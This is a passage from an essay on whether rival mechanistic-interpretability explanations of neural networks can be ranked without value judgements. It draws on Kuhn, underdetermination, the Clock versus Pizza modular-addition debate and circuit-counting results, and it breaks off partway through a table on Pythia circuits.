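# Can competing explanations of a neural network's internals be ranked without value judgements?

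## What is being ranked, and what counts as a value judgement

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the causal steps by which trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Researchers sometimes reach incompatible answers about the same kind of network. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) reported in *A Toy Model of Universality* that small networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a short list) turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the set-up and found no matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They concluded that the networks sort permutations into families called cosets and use those families to get the answer.

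Each group trained many networks and claimed that its algorithm recurred across them. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, cite the pair as a case of divergent explanations of one phenomenon, and blame the lack of rigorous ways to evaluate an interpretation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the two mechanisms mutually inconsistent and use them to raise the problem that philosophers of science call theory choice, which is how to decide which of several rival theories to prefer, and on what grounds. They warn that without good grounds, researchers will either suspend judgement or fall back on their own preferences. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether any grounds are entirely free of preference.

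### An algorithm and a place

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and outputs a simple function of the sum. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input, and a group's activation is the list of numbers its units produce. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the method the network uses, so researchers have to look for it.

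The smallest interesting case is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. Two internal units are enough. For inputs a and b, unit 1 computes a + b, and unit 2 computes a + b − 1, or 0 if that would be negative. The output is unit 1 minus twice unit 2, and anything above one half counts as a 1.

| a | b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
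| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This is a textbook construction with round numbers. Training would give untidier weights, but the parts would be of the same sort.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that an explanation needs both an algorithm (the "what") and a claim about which parts of the network carry out its steps (the "where"). For this network, the algorithm could be "work out whether a OR b holds, work out whether a AND b holds, and answer 1 if OR holds and AND does not". The "where" would be that OR is represented in unit 1, where any positive value means true, and AND in unit 2. An alignment map is a rule that translates activations into the algorithm's variables in this way. Méloux and colleagues require the map to be consistent, so running the network a step and then translating must give the same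 result as translating first and then running the algorithm a step. A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out the algorithm. In a network this small the circuit is the whole network, but researchers hope that in a large one it is a small fraction.

A rival explanation is that the network computes XOR as "a and not b, or else b and not a". Both algorithms have the same truth table, so comparing inputs and outputs cannot separate them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) ties this to a founding idea of causal inference, that interventions identify what observation cannot. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, are right to add that behaviour still gives useful evidence about mechanism, since the way a system fails on unusual inputs can be a signature of a particular algorithm. But XOR has only four inputs,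 none of them unusual, so separating these two algorithms requires evidence from inside the network.

The cruder way to do that is ablation, which means removing a component, often by setting its activation to zero, and observing the output. With unit 2 set to zero, the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which read as OR. The OR/AND explanation predicts this, because its AND variable is now always false. For larger networks, researchers also do the reverse, removing everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the circuit still behaves like the full network. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which it does not.

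Ablation gives good evidence that a behaviour depends on a part, but much weaker evidence about what the part computes. Chughtai and colleagues found that ablating the components used in the matrix algorithm destroyed their networks' performance, while ablating what should be noise under that algorithm did no harm. Stander and colleagues also ran ablations and found that the units tuned to cosets accounted for the performance, so each account was consistent with the ablations run to test it.

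An interchange intervention is a more targeted test. The experimenter replaces an internal value during one run with the value it takes on another input. For example, the "base" input could be (1, 1) and the "source" input (1, 0). Unit 2 is 0 on the source. If the experimenter runs the network on the base input but overwrites unit 2 with that 0, the output becomes 2, which counts as a 1. The same swap in the algorithm replaces the value of AND with false, its value on the source. OR is still true on the base input, so for this swap the algorithm also answers 1.

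Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which they agree:

accuracy = (base–source pairs where network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (all base–source pairs)

Four inputs make sixteen pairs. The OR/AND explanation scores sixteen out of sixteen for each unit. The rival, with "a and not b" in unit 1 and "b and not a" in unit 2, scores only ten when we swap unit 1. So the test can distinguish two algorithms that produce the same outputs. In networks of realistic size, nobody can try every pair, so researchers estimate the score from a random sample.

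The score belongs to a larger programme built on causal abstraction, the relation in which a simpler algorithm mirrors a network's behaviour under matching interventions on both. Méloux and colleagues point out that the score implements this programme only in part, because full causal abstraction would also require an account of every internal state that the explanation leaves out. All these tests aim to measure faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the network does, including when someone alters its internals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes weak faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from strong faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. Both XOR algorithms are weakly faithful to this network, but only the OR/AND one is strongly faithful.

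Interchange-intervention accuracy does not always favour one explanation over another. Méloux and colleagues trained a slightly larger XOR network, with two internal layers of three units each, and tested two candidate algorithms on it. Both reached perfect accuracy, each in more than one place in the network.

### Two ways for the evidence to fall short

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines underdetermination as several incompatible explanations being equally consistent with all the available evidence, and says that it pervades interpretability. The philosophical literature uses the word for two different problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls holist and contrastive underdetermination. The entry criticises the two thinkers most associated with the idea, the physicist Pierre Duhem and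 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, for not properly distinguishing them.

Holist underdetermination arises because a hypothesis yields predictions only together with other assumptions, such as those about instruments and background conditions, so a failed prediction does not show which assumption is false. Duhem's example was an experiment by Foucault on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault found the opposite. Duhem concluded that the experiment refuted the assumptions taken together, but left open whether the mistake was the claim that light consists of particles or some other assumption about how the particles move through matter. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but seems to see none there, can give up that belief, doubt that the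 street is Elm Street, or suspect a hallucination.

Suppose a researcher has the right algorithm for the small XOR network but assigns AND to unit 1 and OR to unit 2. Swapping unit 1 in an interchange intervention then gives agreement on six of sixteen pairs, fewer than with the wrong algorithm. The researcher can't tell from this score alone that the algorithm was right and only the assignment to units was wrong.

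The cut-off is also an assumption. Some swaps push the output to 2 or −1, which the network never produces in normal running, and the perfect score above depended on counting those as 1 and 0. If exact outputs were required, the correct explanation would score ten out of sixteen on unit 2, the same as the wrong algorithm scored with the cut-off.

Contrastive underdetermination occurs when two or more theories fit the same evidence, so the evidence does not settle which is right. This can happen without any failed prediction. Duhem also saw this problem. He argued that even if Foucault had refuted the particle theory of light outright, that would not have proved the wave theory, since light might be something nobody had thought of. Philosophers often illustrate the problem with curves. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many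 of them but leaves infinitely many others.

The encyclopedia also separates cases that are underdetermined only for now from cases that no possible evidence would settle. The distinction matters for networks because we can sometimes run every test of a given kind. One unit of the XOR network, for example, allows only sixteen swaps, so if two explanations pass them all, a larger sample is no help and only a different kind of test could separate them. Méloux and colleagues borrow a term from statistics and say that a set of tests has identifiability when only one explanation can pass it. Contrastive underdetermination in interpretability is therefore usually relative to the chosen tests. This is a weaker problem than the one philosophers raise about physics, and a better test can sometimes fix it.

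Philosophers disagree about how much follows from either predicament. Larry Laudan argued that the radical conclusions depend on treating every logically possible response to the evidence as equally reasonable, when ordinary principles of good reasoning rule most of them out. On Quine's view, though, those principles are also beliefs, open to revision like the rest. The encyclopedia concludes that Laudan's objection does not refute Quine, but also that a gap between evidence and theory does not establish what fills it. Social interests might fill it, as some sociologists of science hold, or something more legitimate might.

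### Nothing in the network is hidden

The older literature on underdetermination did not have to consider systems like neural networks, which have no inaccessible workings. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, describes the contrastive problem as one about the "otherwise inaccessible workings of nature" behind the phenomena. Theories of light were underdetermined for Duhem's contemporaries partly because nobody could see whether light was made of particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers studying a neural network know every weight, can measure every activation exactly and can intervene at any point with arbitrary precision; a physicist in the same position would see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move atoms at will.

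The explanations still compete. The table for the XOR network contains every number the network produces in normal running, but "OR" is not among them. Someone has to propose that variable and a rule for reading it off unit 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the variables in a network's computation to particles in physics, which scientists had to posit before they could find them. Both sides can read the same numbers but disagree about which description fits them, so more precise observation of those numbers would not settle the disagreement.

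One response is constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a good theory only needs to get the observable facts right, whatever it says about the rest. *Causality is Key* applies this view to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A constructive empiricist would use the dictionary for prediction and control without claiming that its entries are the model's real concepts. This position is coherent, but it does not remove the ranking problem, because two dictionaries can serve prediction and control about equally well.

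### Kuhn's five criteria

If the tests leave several explanations standing, researchers need something else to go on. The usual place to start is the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, an essay in his 1977 collection *The Essential Tension*. Critics had accused him of reducing scientific change to mob psychology. He replied with a list of what makes a theory good:

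- Accuracy: within its domain, what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations. For a network, this is agreement between the outputs an explanation predicts and the outputs that occur, with and without interventions.
- Consistency: the theory does not contradict itself, and does not contradict other accepted theories about related matters. An explanation that credits a unit with a step its weights cannot perform would fail here.
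- Scope: its consequences reach well beyond the observations it was first meant to explain, for instance to other inputs or to networks trained separately.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated and confused.
- Fruitfulness: it discloses new phenomena, or relationships among known ones that nobody had noticed.

Kuhn did not claim that the list was complete. He thought accuracy came closest to being decisive, but he considered each of the five imprecise on its own and noted that they repeatedly conflict when used together. His argument about how scientists weigh them starts from these conflicts.

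In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Kuhn's list to neural networks and give formulas for most of it. They define accuracy as the probability of the data already available if the explanation is true, and fruitfulness as the same probability for data that were unavailable when someone devised the explanation. The distinction resembles the one between training and test data in machine learning. They also narrow consistency to the absence of internal contradiction, so agreement with neighbouring theories no longer counts. This is a loss, because a new explanation may require a kind of computation that earlier work has never found in similar networks, and only Kuhn's version counts that against it.

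### Three things that go by the name of value judgement

The complaint that ranking explanations "involves value judgements" can mean at least three things, and people who make or deny it do not always say which.

Ranking explanations often means weighing epistemic values, qualities that people prize because they are thought to serve truth or understanding. Suppose one circuit agrees with the network on 98 per cent of swaps and has forty components, while another agrees on 95 per cent and has six. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fewer components. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, describes appealing to simplicity or generality as a standard way to cope with underdetermination, and asks what standing such criteria have. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, argues that such cases reveal scientists'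 commitments, because a preference between two theories that fit the evidence equally well must come from something other than fit.

In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher John Norton objects to calling the criteria "values" because the word suggests that scientists choose them freely and can agree to differ about them, as people do about what matters in life. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related distinction, using "virtue" for properties that reliably indicate truth and "value" for properties that scientists in fact prize. If simplicity is a virtue in that sense, favouring it is closer to following evidence than to expressing a taste. The question about this kind of judgement is whether anything other than preference determines how much each criterion counts.

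Choosing what an explanation is for is also called a value judgement. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers' practical goals largely determine which level of mechanism matters most, and that one way of dividing up a network may be useful for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. They doubt that there is a single true decomposition. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that depended on this choice of purpose. Critics of a popular search method had warned that its interventions may activate dormant pathways, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Its defenders replied in part that the explanation still allowed prediction and manipulation. Both could be right, given what each wanted from an explanation. There is some reason to expect the ranking to become a matter of fact once someone states the purpose, since whether one explanation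 predicts the effect of swaps better than another doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But a purpose as loose as "understanding" may not determine a ranking at all.

People are most alarmed by value judgements that let moral or practical stakes, such as safety or cost, count in the ranking. These stakes are non-epistemic values. Stander and colleagues close their paper by warning that mistaken trust in illusory interpretability techniques "could be disastrous". An engineer who takes that seriously might demand far more evidence for an explanation that a safety decision depends on than for one about XOR. Longino has argued that non-epistemic values play a role in science generally, in part because evidence alone does not settle what to believe, while other philosophers defend a science free of them. When someone is choosing between two explanations of a network, the question is whether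 the consequences of being wrong may change which one they accept, or only what they do with it afterwards.

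## Checking that two explanations really compete

Two explanations can seem to contradict each other when they are about different things. Before ranking them, a researcher has to specify the behaviour, the inputs on which it occurs, the trained network and the level of detail, and then check whether the explanations still conflict.

Méloux and colleagues wanted to count the explanations that pass the standard tests, so they needed a strict definition of conflict. They call two explanations incompatible if they share an explanatory goal and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations. The difference may be in the algorithm or in which parts of the network carry it out. Changing only the labels, such as swapping 0 and 1, does not make two explanations incompatible.

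When comparing two explanations, it is easy to forget to check that they describe the same network. The matrix and coset accounts of permutation networks came from different sets of networks, and they would not conflict if neither team had claimed that its algorithm recurs in other networks.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Addition modulo 12 works like adding hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. A network trained on this kind of task first turns each number into a vector, a list of values that training adjusts. After training, the vectors often lie on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. With twelve numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150.

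Nanda, Chan and others had found a network that appeared to work by adding the angles, a method that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the Clock algorithm. For 3 + 5 it adds 90 and 150 degrees to get 240, which is the position of 8. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it needs the trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

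sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Both require the network to multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. The network then scores each candidate answer by how well its position matches the combined angle, and outputs the one with the highest score.

The Pizza algorithm adds the vectors themselves, so it needs no such multiplication. The sum of the vectors for 3 and 5 points at 120 degrees, which is half of 240, the angle for 8. The answer to 0 + 8 is also 8, but those vectors point at 0 and 240 degrees, and their sum points at 300, exactly opposite to 120. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions as the same answer. The name comes from picturing the inside of the circle as 24 thin slices, with two opposite slices for each of the twelve answers.

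Absolute values make this possible because they discard the sign. For a direction t, |cos t| − |sin t| is the same at 120 degrees as at 300, and it is close to cos 2t, so the network gets the doubled angle with almost no extra computation. Units like those in the XOR network can compute an absolute value, because |x| is the positive part of x plus the positive part of −x.

The scores for a candidate answer c then differ by one factor:

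Clock score = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on the gap between the two inputs. Here are four sums whose answer is 8:

| Sum | Direction of the added vectors | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 120° | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 120° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 8 | 300° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | none | 1 | 0 |

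The vectors for 1 and 7 cancel, so their sum has no direction to read. The same happens for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, although their answers differ. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

The table also shows why the inputs have to be fixed. On pairs that are equal or one apart, the Pizza score for the right answer never falls below 0.96, so someone who tested only those pairs would have trouble telling the algorithms apart.

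### How Zhong and colleagues told the networks apart

Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 59. Transformers have a mechanism called attention, which weighs each vector by an amount that depends on the inputs, so it can multiply one input's values by another's. One network had normal attention, while the researchers held the attention weights constant in the other so that attention could only add vectors. Both networks learned to add perfectly.

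The first test measures how each output score responds to a small change in either of the two vectors. If only their sum matters, changing the first vector has the same effect as changing the second. Under the Clock algorithm the effects generally differ, because the network multiplies each change by the other vector. The average similarity between the two effects was 99.37 per cent with constant attention and 33.36 per cent with normal attention.

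The next test, called distance irrelevance, uses the gap between the inputs. It divides the typical spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same gap by the spread over all pairs. A low value means that the gap largely determines the score, as the Pizza formula predicts. The constant-attention network got 0.17 and the normal one 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues also reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. This comparison is hard to interpret because a wrong formula can fit quite well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a check on artificial scores, in which the terms of either algorithm accounted for 81 per cent of the variance in data generated from the other. A better test is how much the Pizza terms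 add to a fit that already includes the Clock-style terms. They added 0.19 on artificial Pizza data, but at most 0.0012 on the networks trained for that study.

The single-circle experiment also bears on the part of Méloux and colleagues' definition that concerns location. The constant-attention network ran Pizza on three main circles at once. It got 91.4 per cent of sums right with all three circles left and 32.8 per cent with only one. "Pizza on the first circle" and "Pizza on the second circle" locate the same algorithm in different places, but both are true of this network. They conflict only if someone offers each as the whole explanation.

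Not every network fits one of the two descriptions. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention ranging from constant to normal, and the networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock along that range. Some fell in between, possibly because some of their circles worked one way and some the other. Only about a third of the one-layer networks met the criterion for having circles at all.

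### One algorithm underneath?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are two realisations of one strategy, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem is about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must therefore be 10, the only one below 91 in both series.

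This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 can't be factored this way, and McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar without exact factors. The units tuned to one circle respond to a set of answers that lie close together on that circle, called an "approximate coset". Each circle leaves several possible answers, and the combined scores from a handful of circles single out one.

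They offer several kinds of evidence. In the first layer of every design they trained, they could describe nearly all units as a wave in a plus a wave in b, and in many settings they could replace the units with those waves without losing accuracy. The number of different circles grew with the logarithm of the modulus, and according to their theory, that many is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks of all designs tended to learn circles that correspond to exact cosets.

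McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets so broadly that, as they acknowledge in their proof, any wave-shaped unit responds to one, so the wave fits are not separate evidence for cosets. The logarithmic growth and the preference at 66 are more persuasive, because those results could easily have been different.

Even if the proposal is right, it doesn't make Clock and Pizza the same. McCracken and colleagues compare their strategy to a standard search procedure that programmers can code with different data structures, and they accept that quite different Clock and Pizza circuits could carry it out. They trace the dispute to the word "algorithm". Zhong and colleagues used it for what the circuit on one circle does, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. (Wu and colleagues have attempted a comparable unification for the matrix and coset accounts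 of group multiplication.)

Several of the same researchers then made a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), where they argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. Zhong and colleagues had mostly compared inputs with output scores, whereas this group examined the network's intermediate values. If a network adds angles, all pairs with the same answer should land on the same point of a circle, whereas adding vectors should spread pairs out over a disc.

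They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza, and found a disc in both. In both, the units also responded most strongly when the inputs were close together. They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs drove each unit hardest. The two attention designs gave similar distributions, concentrated on pairs of equal numbers. The distance between these distributions was at most a fifth of the distance from either to that of a design that receives the two vectors side by side. Counting the holes in the shapes also showed the two attention designs to be similar, with mostly discs in the first layer of both.

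These are good reasons to doubt that the released network adds angles, but they do not show that the two types of network are identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both older scores. For the nudge test, they used every combination of inputs and candidate answer, where Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. Neither score always separated the two types, but the differences between them remained statistically significant, and the difference in the nudge test was large. They also found that a few units in normal-attention networks respond to the combined angle. These results fit their section heading, where they call the two "nearly" the same, better than their abstract, where they write that both implement the same algorithm.

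The side-by-side design reveals a further problem with the original tests. Its units form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which the network keeps the two angles separate before combining them later. Nobody had described this design when Zhong and colleagues wrote. Networks that use it respond differently to nudges of the two inputs and have high distance irrelevance, just as a Clock would. The tests could therefore count against Pizza without establishing Clock, which is the problem Duhem saw with theories of light. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, but those scores don't establish that they are Clocks either.

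### Which of these accounts are rivals

On the released network, the Clock and vector addition really compete. They explain the same behaviour on the same inputs at the same stage of the computation, but they predict different positions for 3 + 5 and 0 + 8 once the network has combined the inputs. The Clock predicts that both land on the same point on the rim, while vector addition predicts that they land on opposite sides of the centre. Anyone can check where the network puts them, so deciding between the two explanations doesn't require weighing simplicity or scope.

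The remainder strategy does not compete with either in this way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Clock and Pizza are not equivalent, because a network could implement either without the other. The remainder strategy and the Clock are not equivalent either, but if McCracken and colleagues are right, every Clock network follows the strategy, while some networks that follow it are not Clocks. When the implication holds in only one direction, one account is a less detailed version of the other, and both can be true.

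Sun and Toneva tie each interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction because they found that a definition without levels gives pathological results. In one experiment, they wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and then inspect the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each procedure and measured how easily a simple linear transformation could turn the internal values of one network into those of another. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the counting procedures. Two networks that use different sorting procedures therefore do the same thing if the question is whether they sort, but not if the question is how they sort.

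### Explanatory pluralism and its limits

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Explanations at different levels need not compete. McCracken and colleagues use this scheme to explain why earlier researchers disagreed, and they put the remainder strategy at the level of the problem. That seems wrong, because the problem is only to add modulo n, and the strategy is one of many procedures for doing so. The remainder strategy and the Clock both belong to Marr's middle level, but they differ in how much detail they give. A researcher therefore has to say what the less detailed explanation leaves out, not just that the two are at different levels.

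Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different aims. They give the example of a neuron's firing, which one explanation treats as a single step and another explains in terms of ion channels, with neither more real than the other. They apply this view to sparse autoencoders. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, one entry often splits into several narrower ones, and many take this as a sign that the true set of entries is still missing. On the pluralist view there may be no such set, and the broad and narrow entries may be descriptions at different levels of detail.

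Méloux and colleagues treat two formulations of classical mechanics as a case of contrastive underdetermination, because they make identical predictions even though they posit different entities. The Lagrangian formulation describes a system by its positions and velocities, and the Hamiltonian by its positions and momenta. One could also call them a single theory in two notations. Two explanations of a network might be related like this if they agreed about every possible intervention, and it would then be reasonable to use whichever is more convenient. Clock and vector addition are not related like this, because they disagree about the values inside the network.

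A pluralist still has to reject some explanations. Otherwise the defender of any failed explanation could say that it holds at another level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation in mechanistic interpretability to be about the model itself, to refer to things really present in it, to give causal steps and to be falsifiable. Falsifiability matters most here, because an account that holds "at another level" must still predict something that could turn out false. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Neither position requires keeping the Clock as an account of the released network.

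Being true is not enough either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that every network has a trivial explanation, the complete record of its calculation on a given input. The record is perfectly accurate and even amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. People start to disagree only when they summarise the record and have to decide what may be left out.

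Which explanation is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know which sums will fail if part of the network is damaged needs the detail about individual circles, because a Pizza circle's failures depend on the gap between the inputs. The remainder strategy would be more useful to someone who wants to guess how many circles a network will need for a modulus nobody has tried. The released network processes 3 + 5 the same way in either case.

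Purpose also affects how large a difference has to be to count. Zhong and colleagues classified a network as Pizza when its distance irrelevance was below 0.6, although the setting they varied produced networks on both sides of that line and close to it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues judged two distributions nearly the same even though they differed measurably. The measurements alone don't determine where to put such a cut-off. But a researcher can state it before running the test, and others can check whether moving it would change the verdict.

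## How many explanations pass the standard tests

Zhong and colleagues' tests seemed to favour the Clock until someone thought of another way a network could add. A researcher whose explanation passes its tests generally does not know how many others would also pass. Méloux and colleagues counted the passing explanations for networks small enough to test the candidates one by one.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

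Some researchers find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". Others start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that could be carrying it out ("what-then-where"). Méloux and colleagues tried both on the six-unit XOR network they had trained.

The search for circuits ran each subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output as a separate network. It found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits with a circuit error of zero. A second search looked for ways to interpret each perfect circuit as a set of logic gates. Working layer by layer, it listed the gates each unit could be, given the gates already assigned to the units that feed it, and followed every possibility. It found an average of about 536 interpretations per perfect circuit, or roughly 45,500 in all.

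For the other order, they took the two algorithms that reached perfect interchange-intervention accuracy and tried every way of assigning their variables to groups of units. They found 159 assignments with a perfect score, not counting any assignment contained in a broader one.

They then repeated the searches on many networks trained on various logic gates, with internal layers two to five units wide. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in the narrowest networks to 910,000 in the widest, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network and readings that spread one gate over several units.

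A network trained on more tasks might have fewer possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks three units wide on up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, with no significant change after that. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit then had about seven times as many interpretations.

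Their largest network learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had too many circuits to enumerate, so they searched only the last few layers, which are three units wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. That argument is sound, but the part they searched is the same size as the XOR network. The result shows that a bigger network can end in a small part with many valid circuits, and is little evidence about the layers of 128 units before it.

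### How many of them are really different

These totals depend on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm in two places in the network as two explanations. They also counted two gates as different even if their outputs differ only on inputs the network never receives.

The hand-built XOR network from the first section shows how this inflates the count. Its output unit receives OR and AND, and one could read it as "OR and not AND" or as "exactly one of OR and AND". The two readings disagree only when OR is false and AND is true, which no input can bring about, so both pass a test on normal inputs. An interchange intervention can separate them. If we run the network on (0, 0) and overwrite unit 2 with its value on (1, 1), the output is −2, which counts as 0. "OR and not AND" predicts 0, while "exactly one" predicts 1.

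Another XOR network of the same design had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings in total, and Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from it. Merging the readings that disagree only on combinations the circuit never produces leaves six, which differ only in where they put the cut-offs. Both units in the circuit's first layer respond to how many inputs are 1, so a unit can be read as "not both" with one cut-off and as "neither" with a higher one. In all 24 readings, the first layer supplies "not both" and "neither", which is the OR/AND explanation with its labels reversed.

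The number of distinct assignments in that network shrinks in the same way. Only four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR fitted anywhere, in 12 places altogether. All four are ways of writing "at least one input, and not both", two of them with a redundant step. In all 12 places, the same unit tracks whether both inputs are 1, and two other units each track whether at least one input is 1. Like "Pizza on the first circle" and "Pizza on the second circle", these assignments don't conflict, and a single description that mentions the duplicate units covers them all.

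These results come from one network, and the 24 readings come from one of its dozen sparsest circuits. Larger circuits have far more readings, some of which may be true rivals. So I think the totals are good evidence that more than one explanation passes the tests, but poor evidence of how many rivals there are.

Another way to shorten the list is to count only minimal circuits, since a perfect circuit often stays perfect when an idle connection is added back. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "minimal". A circuit can be minimal because nothing more can be removed from it, or because no perfect circuit in the network is smaller. A procedure that removes parts until it can remove no more guarantees only the first sense, and it may end with a fairly large circuit.

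The paper uses blocking sets to find the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts such that every circuit containing none of them fails. If adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, the smallest selection that includes at least one part from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. There can be several circuits of this size.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of such a tie. Two units, A and B, each copy a single input X, and the output is A OR B. Each unit is enough on its own, a situation that philosophers call overdetermination. If we test circuits by setting everything outside them to zero, the circuit with only A is perfect, and so are the circuit with only B and the circuit with both. Keeping the smallest leaves A alone and B alone. Swapping the names of the two units changes nothing about the network, so no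 rule that treats them alike can choose between them. (Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the sparsest circuit did not leave a single winner.)

An intervention does settle which circuit is correct. When X is 0 and we force A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B ignores A and predicts 0. The circuit with only A fails in the same way when we force B to 1. Only the circuit with both units gets every case right, and we had rejected it for being too big.

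The number of explanations that pass also depends on how much error the test allows. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports a search for small circuits in a simulated network whose wiring follows a map of real nerve connections. With an allowed error of 0.05, the search found a single smallest circuit, which had already been published. With an allowed error of 0.10, at least three different sets of 148 or 149 neurons passed.

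### Circuits in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that networks with six internal units are not a special case. It offers a proof that a language model can have several circuits for the same task that barely overlap and all reproduce the behaviour to within a small error. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the model that some different ones must add up to nearly the same output. When the model clearly favours one answer, nearly the same output gives the same answer. But this shows only that such circuits exist. A circuit can match on one task by coincidence, as two shopping lists can come to the same total, and such a circuit may explain nothing.

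*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies the circuits that a standard search finds in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models have between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. In the copying task, each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model should produce the target. The researchers grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, drew prompts from each band, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. The copying rule is the same in all five conditions.

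Their search method, ACDC, goes through the connections between a model's components and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. They ran it three times per condition on fresh prompts, which gave 75 circuits. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

| Model size | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by connections found in all five conditions |
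|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
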